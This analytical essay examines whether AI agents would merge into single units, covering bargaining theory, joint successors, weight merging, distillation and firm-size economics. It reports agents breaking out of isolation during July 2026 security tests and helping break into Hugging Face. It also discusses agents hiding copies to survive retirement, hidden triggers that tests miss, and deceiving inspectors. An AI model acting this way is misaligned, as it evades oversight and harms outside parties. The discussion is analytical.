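The agents must also agree on a common scale for their utility functions before the weights have a definite meaning. Multiplying a utility function by ten changes none of the choices an agent would make on its own. But if the second agent's scores are multiplied by ten in the square-root sum, the first goal gets about 2 units instead of 69. Each agent therefore has a reason to exaggerate its scores.

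Later events can also shift the division. If a discovery doubles what each unit contributes to the second goal, the first goal's share falls from 69 to about 53. In the linear case, everything now goes to the second goal, since 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6.

### When the agents disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. Critch and Russell use a story to show what goes wrong when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake nobody has seen yet. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90 percent sure it is green.

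If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, because each is 90% sure the cake is the colour that wins them all of it. Both prefer this bet, although neither cares about the colour itself. If they had both thought red and green equally likely, each would have expected only 15 from the bet, and they would have shared the cake.

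To carry out this bet, the robot has to give more weight to whoever predicted better, so it cannot look at the cake and then maximise a fixed weighted sum. It can start with equal weights and multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner gave to what happened. After a red cake, the weights are 0.45 and 0.05, or nine to one. Three separate predictions that went the same way would make the ratio 729 to one.

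Agents that disagree about the world could therefore build a successor that eventually serves only one of them, and both could have agreed to this in advance because each expected to be the one served. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and don't want to revise their own any further. AIs that exchanged evidence freely might have fewer such disagreements, and fixed weights would then be enough.

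### Building a successor both sides can trust

Once two agents agree on a goal, they still have to build an agent that pursues it. In the usual proposal, they agree on a design, build the successor at a site they both watch, move their resources to it in stages, and shut themselves down once it has everything. Ideally, the design ensures that if one agent cheats, the other benefits.

Two agents that build a successor together can both see every file that goes into it and every step of its training. This is an advantage over inspecting a finished partner, which may have picked up hidden instructions long ago while somebody else was training it. It is perhaps the best reason to think that merging could be easier than contracting, since a contract leaves each agent dealing with a system it did not build. But the agents could use the same site to build something much smaller, such as an arbiter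 that holds a deposit from each of them and pays out under their contract, and get a good part of the benefit while remaining separate.

It isn't clear what two agents could prove by watching a neural network being trained. They could read a short program and know what it does, but a neural network's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, and even a complete record of its training does not show how it will act in every situation. The builders would therefore have to rely partly on tests, which can miss behaviour that appears only under particular conditions.

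Those conditions can be very narrow. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a model to love a certain animal, had it write only sequences of numbers, and trained a second model on them. When the animal was the wolf, the second model in the most successful version mentioned wolves in about half of its answers, as long as the test began with the same standard prompt as the training. Without that prompt, it mentioned wolves in about 13 percent of its answers, not far above the 9 percent for a model not trained on the numbers, so a partner who left out the prompt would have found very little.

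Letting a partner inspect the successor also requires an agent to reveal its methods, and its skills too if the successor starts from that agent's own weights. The partner could then break off the talks and keep a copy of what it was shown. A neutral inspector who reports only whether the design passes would reduce this risk, but the agents would first have to make sure they can trust the inspector.

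Transferring resources to the successor in stages limits how much either agent can lose to the other. If each agent holds 100 units and they hand over 10 at a time, an agent that fails to match its partner's latest instalment comes out ahead by only 10. But the successor then becomes the danger. After six rounds it holds 120 units, and the two original agents have 80 between them. If resources amount to power, the originals can no longer overrule the successor, so they must find any serious flaw in it by then.

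Retiring the original agents looks like the weakest step in a merger. Others can watch a person who has promised to step down, because that person has only one body, but an agent can leave a copy of itself on a server its partner doesn't know about. Deleting the visible copy therefore does little to prove that the agent is gone. A hidden copy might not be much of a threat without resources, but it would still have its old goal, and the successor would have to keep guarding against it.

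Checking a joint successor is therefore likely to take more effort than building it, and nobody knows how much effort the checking would take. The same checking would help with contracts, because an agent that can prove what a successor will do can perhaps also prove what it will do itself.

### Agents without a written goal

A weighted sum requires utility functions to add, and no one has identified any in today's language models. What these models pursue depends on both their weights and the instructions they receive. Critics of the idea that AIs could merge easily compare an AI holding another's model weights to a person holding a business partner's brain scan. The scan contains the information in some sense, but nobody would treat it as a contract. If the comparison holds, AIs are not obviously better placed than people to merge their values.

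Defenders answer that the agents could merge without writing their goals down. If they can isolate the part of each network that scores outcomes, they can train a successor to maximise an average of the two scores. They would still have to understand the scores well enough to put them on a common scale. If they cannot isolate that part, they might negotiate over what the successor should be like and build a compromise by other means. This seems possible, but it would probably take much more work than averaging two scores.

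Another reply is that competition will favour AIs whose goals are easy to separate out, because they can combine with each other and benefit. This may be right, though it assumes that merging is beneficial. Designers can also explore a much wider range of minds than evolution has, and some of those minds should be far better at coordinating than people. But two AIs from that wider range could also differ more in their goals and ways of thinking than any two people do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

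AIs will differ in how well they can coordinate. If this ability grows gradually, the first mergers should be partial and clumsy, and people should have some chance to notice them and respond. Defenders rightly point out that gradual growth could still eventually lead to near-perfect merging, but contracts between separate agents would presumably improve over the same period.

### Averaging the weights

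Weight merging is already in use. A developer fine-tunes copies of a base model, training each one further on a different kind of task. The developer then averages the resulting weight changes and adds the average, perhaps scaled up or down, to the base model's weights.

The method can take very little computing. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) combined specialists in mathematics, following instructions and carrying out tasks over many steps, all derived from one model with 8 billion weights. The best merge took minutes on an ordinary processor and recovered about 99 percent of what the specialists had gained over the base model, though choosing its settings took extra computing for tests. Results were worse for smaller models and for specialists that interfered more with each other.

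Other merges produce a model much worse than the base it came from. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 merges and found that seven had this result, while the other fifteen did no harm. Averaging a mathematics specialist with a programming specialist produced a model that scored 49.5 percent across six tests, compared with 68 percent for the base.

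The trouble is that specialists change the same weights in different directions. If one raises a weight by 3 and the other lowers it by 3, the average change is zero and both lessons are gone. Lee and colleagues measure this interference by the variance of the changes. It is 9 in this case, and would be 1 if the changes were 3 and 1. Their warning score for a merge is

*c* × √(*I*/*K*)

where *I* is the average interference, *K* is the number of specialists and *c* is the factor that scales the average change. The statistics behind it take about two minutes to compute for a model with 7 billion weights. *Model Merging* (2026), a thesis from May, lists a cheap advance test of this kind among the things the field still lacked. The score is a partial answer, since it caught five of the seven failures without condemning any harmless merge. For 14 merges the team predicted the outcome beforehand,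 and it got 12 right.

The same team also devised a repair that keeps only the changes that stand out clearly from the disagreement. It brought the merged mathematics and programming model back to 67.8 percent, about the same as the base model. On a harder mathematics test, the repaired model scored 30.2 and the mathematics specialist scored 53.6. The repair prevented a collapse, but the merged model still lacked much of the skill that had made the merge attractive.

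Specialisation can make two models impossible to merge. Lee and colleagues trained one copy of a model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), merging them did no harm. Training on up to a billion more tokens at a higher learning rate made each copy better in its own field, but the merged model then scored 20 points below the base model. If the same is true of agents, those with the most to offer each other may be the hardest to combine by averaging.

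Merging off-the-shelf models gives modest results. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged random selections from twelve public specialist models for each of four base models. Only the simplest method reliably improved on the base model and every specialist, generally by less than 1 percent.

In all these mergers, the models shared an ancestor. Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026), in *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, state that averaging works only for models with a common starting point. Two networks can perform the same calculation with their neurons in a different order. If the first neuron of one network responds to dates and the fifth neuron of the other does, averaging the two first neurons mixes unrelated things. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this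 difference in order as something a merge has to resolve, and models with a common ancestor largely avoid the problem.

Some methods can combine models that don't share an ancestor. *A correlation-permutation approach for speech-music encoders model merging* (2025) reorders the neurons of a speech network and a music network to match before combining them. *Symphony-MoE* (2025) uses a similar alignment to join separately trained models as parts of one larger model, without averaging away what each does best. But the main methods in *Model Merging* still assume a shared ancestor, and they exclude models with different designs or different ways of splitting text into tokens. Agents from rival developers probably could not merge this way at present.

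### Training one model on several

Distillation, which means training one model to imitate others, avoids some of these problems. In the version that many developers now use, the new model (the student) writes an answer, and a specialist in that kind of task rates each token by the probability the specialist would have given it. Training then shifts the student towards the specialist's choices. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists into one model this way. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) attributes the preference for this method to a see-saw effect in older methods such as averaging, where improving one skill often damages another.

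The clearest comparison of merging methods is in *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), by a team from the Chinese video company Kuaishou and several universities. The team trained six specialists until they were far from their shared starting model. Averaging methods recovered between 24 and 42 percent of the specialists' average gain, and the full distillation method recovered 97 percent. Distillation took 550 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), plus 35 for a final round on the weakest skill. At an assumed three dollars an hour, that is less than $2,000, excluding the cost of training the specialists.

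The final round raised general reasoning almost to the specialist's level, but two other skills each dropped by about a point. Averaging gave distillation a better starting point. The main stage recovered 91 percent of the gain when it started from the average of all the models, compared with 71 percent when it started from the original model.

Xie and colleagues found that having the student learn from its own answers took 15 to 23 times as many GPU-hours as ordinary fine-tuning on the specialists' recorded answers, for about the same accuracy. But in Liang and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning recovered only 11 percent. One likely explanation is that the specialists in the Kuaishou experiment had moved much further from their common ancestor. Some of the gap may also come from the settings, because Liang and colleagues ran the competing methods at the learning rate they used for their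 own, and Xie and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning does best at about five times the rate that suits the other approach.

Distillation depends less on a common ancestor than averaging does. Liang and colleagues' method needs one because it starts from an average. Fine-tuning on recorded answers requires only text, so a developer can train its model on a rival's outputs, as Musk admitted xAI had done with OpenAI's.

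### Why combined skills are not combined goals

These experiments combined skills, but none combined the goals of two independent agents. The six Kuaishou specialists had no conflicting interests, and the researchers decided which of them would teach which task. *Solar Open 2* likewise sends each prompt to exactly one teacher.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes a little closer, because one of its two teachers is an expert in reasoning and long tasks and the other in being helpful and safe, which sounds like joining a capable agent to a well-behaved one. Here too, however, the developer chooses the teacher by type of task, so the two never have to settle a disagreement over a single decision. A joint successor would face such decisions all the time, and the agents that made it would no longer be there to settle them.

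Some researchers have averaged models trained for competing objectives, which is the closest thing to a test of merging goals. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) reports on models trained with various weights on a reward and on harmlessness. For a new weighting, averaging two models came closer to the target overall than using the existing model with the nearest weighting. But when the target put 0.9 of the weight on the reward, the averages fell well short of a model trained directly for it. These results come from a single training run, so the exact figures may not hold up.

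*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that averaging models trained on separate rewards does not always give a Pareto-optimal result, meaning that some other model could do better on one reward without doing worse on the other. The proof covers almost all the penalties the paper considers for keeping a model close to where it started, which training usually includes. Two agents that had agreed to weight their rewards 0.6 and 0.4 therefore could not rely on averaging their parameters in that proportion to carry out the deal.

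A student model can still learn a teacher's dispositions along with its skills. A student that copies a cautious teacher's answers will probably become more cautious on similar tasks. It is doubtful that traits also pass through unrelated data. In the experiments with number sequences, Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when training adjusted all the weights instead of a small add-on to them. An agent could hardly count on its goal surviving in a model trained on the agent's answers. Safety training may be just as easy to lose. Lee and colleagues warn that merging could remove it, but their tests measured only ability.

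### Replacing the partner

An agent that cannot merge with its partner may be able to replace it. The warehouse agent could copy itself, train the copy on a year of the forecaster's predictions and let their contract expire. The forecaster would lose a customer but remain independent. If it had no other customers and shut down, the number of independent units would fall without a merger. The replacement is an absorption only if the warehouse agent also takes over the forecaster's servers, data and customers and runs its own copies there.

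Contracts may forbid such copying, as OpenAI's terms did. Where nothing prevents it, cheap copying weakens the dependence that the argument assumes. In the earlier example, the warehouse agent earned 100 with the forecaster and 20 without it. If a copy could supply 90% of the 80 that the forecaster adds, the warehouse agent's outside option would rise to 92, before subtracting the cost of training, and its dependence would fall from 80 to 8.

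The agent would still depend on whatever it could not copy, such as chips, licences, customers or a stream of data that only the partner can collect. Averaging or distilling models cannot combine these. They have to be transferred through a purchase or contract, which firms can already use, or through a joint successor. Averaging and distillation, which have become easier to do, therefore mainly address dependence on skill, where an agent may be able to copy what it needs and have no reason to merge.

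## Whether cheaper coordination favours one large unit or many trading ones

AI agents that could merge easily might stay separate if trading with each other became even easier. The fourth premise is that the cost of contracting falls less than the cost of merging, which rules this out.

By Coase's rule, a firm keeps the same boundary if the costs of trading on the market and of organising work in-house both halve. It shrinks if market costs fall faster, and grows if in-house costs fall faster.

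Knowing that AI will make coordination cheap is therefore not enough to predict whether there will be one unit or many. Models of AI and firm size make different predictions largely because they tend to focus on one of the two costs.

### Cheaper trade between separate agents

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could lower the cost of finding and negotiating deals, enforcing contracts and verifying who the other party is. The title refers to the possibility that AI could remove most of the frictions that explain why firms exist in Coase's theory. In slides for a talk on this work, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) add that many transaction costs are labour costs, which AI might lower radically.

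Agents could also create new frictions, such as the congestion and price obfuscation that Shahidi and colleagues mention. For example, if requesting a quote takes no effort, a seller may receive thousands of requests from agents that will never buy. The economists treat the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) describes how many small units might work together in a structure shaped like an hourglass. At the top, a person tells a single interface what they want. At the bottom, many specialised agents compete to do the work. A thin layer of shared rules in the middle sends each task to suitable agents, checks permissions and tests the results.

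The shared rules save a lot of work. If each of 100 agents needs a custom connection to every other, somebody has to maintain 4,950 connections, and a 101st agent adds 100 more. With a common standard, each agent needs only one connection, so there are 100 in total and a new agent adds just one more.

Somebody still has to check the work, and in this model that decides whether small units can survive. Klein and Wieczorek write the cost of checking one task as

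*b* × *k*<sup>*γ*</sup> + *d* × *q* × *k*²

*k* is the number of agents working on the task, and *b* and *d* set how much effort the two kinds of check take. The first term covers separate checks on each agent's work. If the same tests can serve many agents, *γ* is below 1 and this term grows slowly. The second term covers checks that the agents' results fit together, and *q* is the share of agents whose results must be consistent with each other.

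Suppose *b* and *d* are both 1 and *γ* is 0.5. If no results have to fit together (*q* is 0), checking costs 2 with four agents and 4 with sixteen. If *q* is 0.1, it costs 3.6 with four agents and 29.6 with sixteen. Small units can therefore divide up research or drafting, where people can review each document separately. Klein and Wieczorek do not expect them to take over the ledgers banks use to settle payments, because every entry in those has to agree with the others.

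They also describe four ways in which coordination could become centralised again:

- The company that runs the middle layer might gain control of agents' identities, reputations or prices, and charge everyone for access.
- An interface that keeps changing might strain its users so much that it becomes a new bottleneck.
- Mistakes might stay expensive after computing has become cheap. If an agent has a 1 percent chance of ruining a contract worth $1 million, the expected loss is $10,000, however little the computing costs.
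- Clients might pay firms mainly to take responsibility for what agents do, and liability could then collect in a few hands.

Klein and Wieczorek worry most about a gatekeeper that also takes on the liability, since it would in effect be a vertically integrated firm. The small agents would depend on this gatekeeper, but it could replace any of them, so it would not have formed through a merger of mutually dependent agents. Such one-sided dependence gives the stronger party little reason to share control.

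Their expectations about how easily clients can switch are in some tension. They expect clients to replace poor agents instantly, which would keep dependence low. But they also expect a specialised agent to gain its advantage by learning from a client's emails, contracts and past exceptions, which a competitor could not easily obtain. A client whose agent has spent two years learning its business would find that agent hard to replace. That learning is a relationship-specific investment, and it could bring back the hold-up problem that low transaction costs were supposed to avoid.

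The theory is also largely untested. Klein and Wieczorek acknowledge that they assume *γ* is below 1 rather than derive it, and their early evidence is anecdotal. They disclose that they founded a company that builds infrastructure for this market.

Contracts between separate agents depend on institutions as well as technology. Hadfield and Koh point out that records of past behaviour help future partners avoid cheats, but that agents might be able to erase or falsify them. They cite a model by Pei in which participants can tamper with their records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among participants with long lifespans, but can sometimes survive among those with medium ones. A single owner that keeps the records of all its agents needs such institutions less. If trustworthy records and identities take many years to build, contracting could stay expensive even after agents become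 very good at negotiating, as the fourth premise requires.

### Cheaper organisation inside one unit

AI could also weaken the forces that stop firms from growing. In Oliver Williamson's 1967 model, which Klein and Wieczorek discuss, managers lose some control at every layer of a hierarchy. If each layer passes on 90 percent of the information that matters, four layers pass on about 66 percent. If AI raised the figure for each layer to 99 percent, four layers would pass on about 96 percent, and a much larger firm might become workable.

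Klein and Wieczorek accept that this could produce larger firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics or manufacturing. They expect firms to trade instead where knowledge changes quickly, as in law, medicine and software, because a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over many clients. If following changes in tax law costs 100 a year, a specialist with 50 clients can cover it by charging each 2, while a firm doing this alone pays the full 100. This is a good reason to buy the service from a specialist, but it doesn't show that the specialist has to be independent. One company could own specialists in fifty fields and sell all their services to outsiders.

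Hadfield and Koh suggest that a larger firm could also have an advantage in improving its agents. Agents' work produces data that can improve them, and a firm can copy each improvement to all its agents at once. A firm with ten times as many agents would collect roughly ten times as much data. This advantage could keep growing if AI continues to benefit from more data after a human organisation would have stopped learning much. It would be smaller if the leading developers sold the same improvements to everyone.

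Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, separate how well workers do their own tasks from how well they coordinate. In the paper's worked example, a firm with *m* workers produces

output per worker = *L* × *e*<sup>1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)</sup> × (1 + *m*)<sup>*c* − 1</sup>

*L* is the workers' skill. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The last factor is the drag from having more colleagues to deal with, and it weakens as coordination ability, *c*, approaches 1. Output per worker peaks where a little more division of labour gains exactly as much as the extra colleagues cost:

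best firm size = 1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1

Imas and colleagues describe the formula as somewhat ad hoc, so the exact sizes matter less than how they change. The table applies the formula to twelve coders with a skill of 1.8, who can work in two firms of six or one of twelve.

| Coordination ability | Best firm size | Output of two firms of six | Output of one firm of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 59.5 | 57.2 |
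| 0.90 | 16.5 | 79.7 | 84.1 |
| 0.97 | About 57 | 91.3 | 100.6 |
| 1.05 | No limit | 106.7 | 123.5 |

At 0.75, the value the paper assigns to human coders, two firms produce 2.3 units more than one, which is only about 4 percent of their output. If the two firms had to trade with each other and lost more than this through hold-up or bad contracts, they would do better to merge. At about 0.81, one firm and two firms produce the same amount. Above that, the single firm produces more, even if the two would have lost nothing by trading.

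Skill does not appear in the formula for the best size. If AI coders became twice as skilled but no better at working together, every firm would produce twice as much and none would have a reason to grow. Rapid progress on tests of individual ability is therefore weak evidence that AI will produce larger organisations.

In this example the coordination threshold is 1. Above it, output per worker keeps rising as the organisation grows, so a larger firm always has lower costs than a smaller one. Imas and colleagues think AI might cross the threshold because copies of one model could pass on their complete working state and pursue the same objective, whereas people forget, explain things badly and look after their own careers. They say it is an empirical question whether AI will cross it.

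### Why small firms can survive above the threshold

A firm benefits from its size only if it can sell enough. Imas and colleagues compare a very large market with a niche market, where buyers would take at most 200 units even if the product were free. They find that one giant AI firm takes over the large market, while human teams can survive in the niche.

Suppose six people with complementary skills make 13.8 units each, and each will work for 0.25. Their product costs about 0.018 a unit. They compete with an AI firm whose copies each have a skill of 3, a coordination ability of 1.2 and a running cost of 1. Nine copies can make slightly more than the 200 units that the niche could absorb, but at about 0.044 a unit. The AI firm would need about 340 copies to match the human team's cost per unit, and it would then make almost 19,000 units, far more than the niche could absorb.

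With a coordination ability of 1.05, the AI firm would need more than ten billion copies to match the human team. Crossing the threshold by a small margin might therefore change little in a market of ordinary size. The team also survives because its members are paid little. If each person cost 1, as much as an AI copy, the team's product would cost about 0.072 a unit, and the AI firm could undercut it at either level of coordination ability.

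Once a firm has grown to supply the whole market, further improvements in coordination can reduce its number of agents, because fewer copies can do the same work. It would still be a single firm, so agent counts are a poor measure of consolidation.

Limited demand also does less to keep firms small if one firm can enter many markets. Even if each market needs only nine copies of an agent, a firm could run nine thousand by operating in a thousand markets. Hadfield and Koh think AI might encourage this, because skills learned in one industry may transfer to another and because AI could make it cheaper to manage unrelated businesses together.

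Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023) model firms that can merge to combine their capabilities or split to divide them. In their model, as AI makes it cheaper to hold different capabilities in one firm, and as different markets come to value similar capabilities, the economy shifts abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones that operate across a wide range of industries.

A gradual fall in costs could have a sudden effect. Suppose that any two businesses would gain 5 a year by sharing their skills but would spend 6 a year on managing the combination. Nobody merges at that cost, or when it falls to 5.5. When it falls to 4, every pair would gain 1 a year by merging, and they may all do so at about the same time. If the gains and costs varied more from pair to pair, the change would be more gradual.

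Separate firms do merge in Chen, Elliott and Koh's model, unlike in that of Imas and colleagues. But they merge to use their capabilities more widely, which can benefit firms that have never traded with each other. Atalay and his co-authors offered a similar explanation for why real firms own production chains whose parts hardly trade with each other. The case for a few large firms also has less independent support than it may seem to, since Andrew Koh co-wrote this model, *Organizing Intelligence* and the chapter with Hadfield.

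### Copies with one objective

*Organizing Intelligence* gives a reason to expect large organisations but leaves open whether dependent agents with different goals would merge. Its main limit on this question is that it treats AI workers as copies of one system with one objective. A firm grows by running more copies, and smaller rivals may close because they cannot match its costs. That would be consolidation, but it would not require agents with different goals to form a single unit.

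Each agent in the worked example also has the same coordination ability whichever agents it works with, and a firm's ability is the average of its members'. Real agents might work very well with their own copies and badly with a stranger. Suppose copies of the warehouse agent have an ability of 0.97 among themselves, but only 0.75 once the forecasting agent and its copies join them. The best firm size is then about 57 without the forecaster and 6 with it, so the warehouse agent would have good reason to grow by copying itself and keep the forecaster as a supplier.

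The model represents dependence through workers with complementary skills. A coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer has the reverse. A firm's weaker skill lowers its overall skill, so a firm with only one type of worker has an overall skill of 1.8, while one with an even mixture has 5. Six coders and six writers produce 59.5 units in two firms of one type each, and 165.3 in two mixed firms. A single mixed firm of all twelve produces 158.9, so the workers do best in two mixed firms, even though each type gains a lot from working with the other.

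The example also leaves out contracts between firms, which the fourth premise requires us to consider. The firms sell a finished product and cannot buy writing from one another, so coders and writers can combine their skills only by working for the same employer. We therefore cannot use the model to judge whether a coding firm would do nearly as well by hiring a writing firm under contract. If contracts worked perfectly, much of the gain from 59.5 to 165.3 might be available without shared ownership.

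The paper also assumes that the parties have no difficulty reaching agreement. An industry is stable only if no outsider could reorganise it and leave everyone at least as well off, after compensation. In effect, the parties carry out any reorganisation that would benefit the whole group. Actual agents might disagree about how to divide the gain, or doubt that they would receive the compensation.

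Imas and colleagues do not forecast a single giant firm. They note that regulation, competition between AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent one from taking over.

### How well teams of agents work now

In tests that Imas and colleagues review, adding agents increases output less than proportionally. They cite Ord's (2026) estimates that a team's output grows roughly as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. At those rates, a hundred agents would produce about 9 to 23 times as much as one.

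In the worked example, that power corresponds to coordination ability and would give a best size of only about two to four agents. The comparison is rough because Imas and colleagues chose the figure of 1.75 for illustration. The estimates also ignore time, and a hundred agents that do 20 times the work of one may be worth their cost to someone who needs the answer today.

How much performance a team loses depends on the task. Imas and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues (2025) found performance 39 to 70 percent lower with additional agents in sequential planning, where each step builds on the last. Uncoordinated groups also magnified early errors by up to 17 times. An agent that inherits a mistaken plan may make the result worse even if it does its own part correctly.

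Cemri and colleagues (2025) found that teams of language-model agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. The causes included agents working at cross purposes, information lost in handovers, and faulty checking. The failure rates alone don't measure the effect of teamwork, since a single agent might have failed on many of the same tasks. The models of 2025 were also much weaker than today's, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains.

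More recent evidence still suggests that agents have trouble coordinating. According to Imas and colleagues, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said in September 2026 that agents trained together easily end up working independently instead of dividing the work. He attributed less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination among agents, and the rest to single agents that can work for longer. Imas and colleagues also cite results in which adding agents produced about half the gain of letting one agent reason for longer. A developer with extra computing power may therefore do better to give it to one agent than to build a team.

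How a team shares information may matter as much as how many members it has. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Liu (2026) simulated 8,000 tasks under seven forms of organisation and also ran real language-model agents on work such as software repair and legal review. Teams that imitated human committees or hierarchies often did worse when handovers lost information, when the agents shared the same errors, or when checking took too much effort. Teams did better when they kept a lasting record of the task that every member could inspect, or when they changed their structure to suit the task.

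Liu calls the cost of making one agent's information usable by another a contextual transaction cost. A team is worthwhile only if its gains from specialising, working in parallel, comparing approaches and checking results exceed the costs of sharing information, computing and oversight. The simulation results presumably reflect some of the costs Liu wrote into them, so the runs with real agents are more persuasive evidence.

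Contextual transaction costs arise between two agents even if they have the same owner, so merging would not remove them. But if teams are effective because they share records, a single owner has an advantage, because it can give all its agents access to everything. Separate owners would have to decide how much to reveal to a partner that might use the information to bargain harder or to replace them. They could limit access to one task or appoint a neutral party to hold the records, though either arrangement would add to the cost of contracting.

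Agents can sometimes coordinate on a large scale without being told to. During security tests in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages. About 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues treat this as a breakdown of coordination, because the agents acted on false beliefs about their test and abandoned their assigned work. It was certainly a failure of control, but it also suggests that poor results on assigned teamwork may understate how well agents can organise when they find a common purpose.

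Imas and colleagues cite early evidence that start-ups built around AI employed 25 percent fewer people than similar start-ups and had flatter hierarchies. This fits their model, in which more skilled AI changes who works in a firm without making the firm larger. The smaller headcount is weak evidence that production is splitting into smaller units, because a start-up with ten employees may run thousands of agents. Imas and colleagues recommend counting both a firm's employees and the computing power it rents for its agents.

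They also recommend measuring how output changes as developers add identical copies, each with the same computing power. That would show how close AI is to the coordination threshold, but testing the fourth premise would also require separate owners. Researchers could give a long project to ten agents with one owner, one goal and shared records, and the same project to ten agents whose owners earn separate profits and deal with each other only by contract. The premise would look stronger if the jointly owned team's lead grew as the models improved. If the lead shrank, better AI would be making common ownership less necessary.

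## Who agrees to merge, and on what terms

Two agents that could merge easily and benefit from it still have to agree on terms, unless one can impose them on the other. The fifth premise assumes that they will somehow reach agreement, but negotiations can fail even when both sides would gain from a deal.

A willing agent must expect at least its outside option. If two agents would earn *T* together and *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> apart, both can gain from a merger whenever *T* is greater than *d*<sub>1</sub> + *d*<sub>2</sub>. If they split the gain equally,

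second agent's share = ½ (*T* + *d*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)

and the first agent gets the rest. Say they earn 100 together, and 30 and 20 apart. The gain is 50, so each gets 25 on top of its outside option, which makes 55 and 45. The equal split is an assumption, and an agent that can wait longer may get more. Both would gain from any split that gives the first agent between 30 and 80.

Agents considering a merger usually trade with each other already, so their alternative is to keep trading under a contract. If the contract pays them 50 and 42, and they would earn 100 merged, merging adds only 8 to their joint income. A good contract therefore leaves them little to bargain over, and a small misjudgement by either one can prevent the merger.

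### How specialising changes the terms

Suppose the second agent adapts itself to its partner's needs until it could earn only 5 alone. The gain from staying together is now 65, and an equal split gives the agents 62.5 and 37.5. They still earn 100 together, but the second agent gets 7.5 less because it would be worse off if talks failed.

The measure of dependence taken from Emerson does not reflect this shift. Each agent would now lose 32.5 if the other left, up from 25. An equal split of the gain always makes these two losses the same, so the agents can be equally dependent on each other while the terms get steadily worse for one of them.

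An agent would normally specialise only if doing so raised the joint income. Under the formula, the second agent breaks even if the joint income rises by as much as its outside option falls, which is 15 here. If the joint income rises only to 110, the first agent gets 67.5 and the second gets 42.5. The pair gains 10, but the second agent loses 2.5, so it should refuse to specialise unless its partner compensates it.

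These terms still describe a merger, because both agents' claims count. If they split the gain equally and the first agent could earn 30 alone, the second gets at least 35, even if it could earn nothing by itself. The terms approach absorption when the first agent gains alternatives while the second loses them. If the first agent learns most of its partner's work and could earn 90 alone, the split becomes 92.5 and 7.5. The first agent could also make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, leaving the second agent with little more than its outside option of 5. Or it could reduce that outside option further, as some hosts seem to do to their symbionts.

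An agent that foresees this has good reason to keep a second supplier or an unused skill. In the example, the second agent's share rises by 7.5 if it can earn 20 alone instead of 5, so it should be willing to pay up to 7.5 to keep that ability, even if it never uses it. The expense is a waste for the pair as a whole, because it only changes how they divide the 100.

A firm that wants to keep an unused skill must keep paying the people who have it, whereas an agent needs only a backup. This should slow the drift towards absorption. But a backup would not preserve the agent's customers, so the agent could restore its skills and still have nobody to sell to.

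### Deals that fail although both sides would gain

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when a settlement would leave both better off. In his example, two sides can agree on how to divide $100, or they can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth an average of $30 to each side ($50 minus the $20 it pays), so both should prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if both are certain of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them.

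Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would agree about their chances. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. They could tell each other what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal.

The same problem can prevent a merger. Suppose the first agent could earn 30 alone and does not know whether its partner could earn 20 or 60 alone. It thinks the two equally likely, and it can make one final offer:

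- If it offers 60, the partner accepts either way, and the first agent keeps 40.
- If it offers 20, it keeps 80 when the partner is weak. When the partner is strong, the partner leaves and the first agent gets 30. The average is 55.

The first agent therefore does better by offering 20, and half the time the two stay apart even though merging would have earned them 10 more. Offering 60 would be better only if it thought the partner was more than 80 percent likely to be strong. A strong partner can't solve this by saying it is strong, since a weak partner would say the same. Fearon proves a similar result for states. In his model, one state makes a single final demand, and statements that don't directly affect either side's payoff change neither the demand nor the risk of war.

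AI agents might be able to back up such claims. The first agent could promise 60 to any partner whose strength an inspector confirms, and a weak partner would gain nothing by asking for the inspection. But an agent can lose some advantages by disclosing them. If the partner's strength is a buyer unknown to the first agent, naming the buyer lets the first agent approach it directly. Fearon makes the same point about states, which may weaken their chances in a war by revealing how they plan to win it. A neutral inspector could keep the details secret, if both agents trusted it. More capable AI may also be better at deceiving inspectors, and nobody knows whether detection or deception would improve faster.

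The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between powerful AIs, expects credible commitments to create new opportunities for cooperation. It also warns that they could let several parties lock in incompatible demands. If one agent has bound itself to accept no less than 65 and the other no less than 45, they cannot agree on how to divide 100, even if both would otherwise have settled for less.

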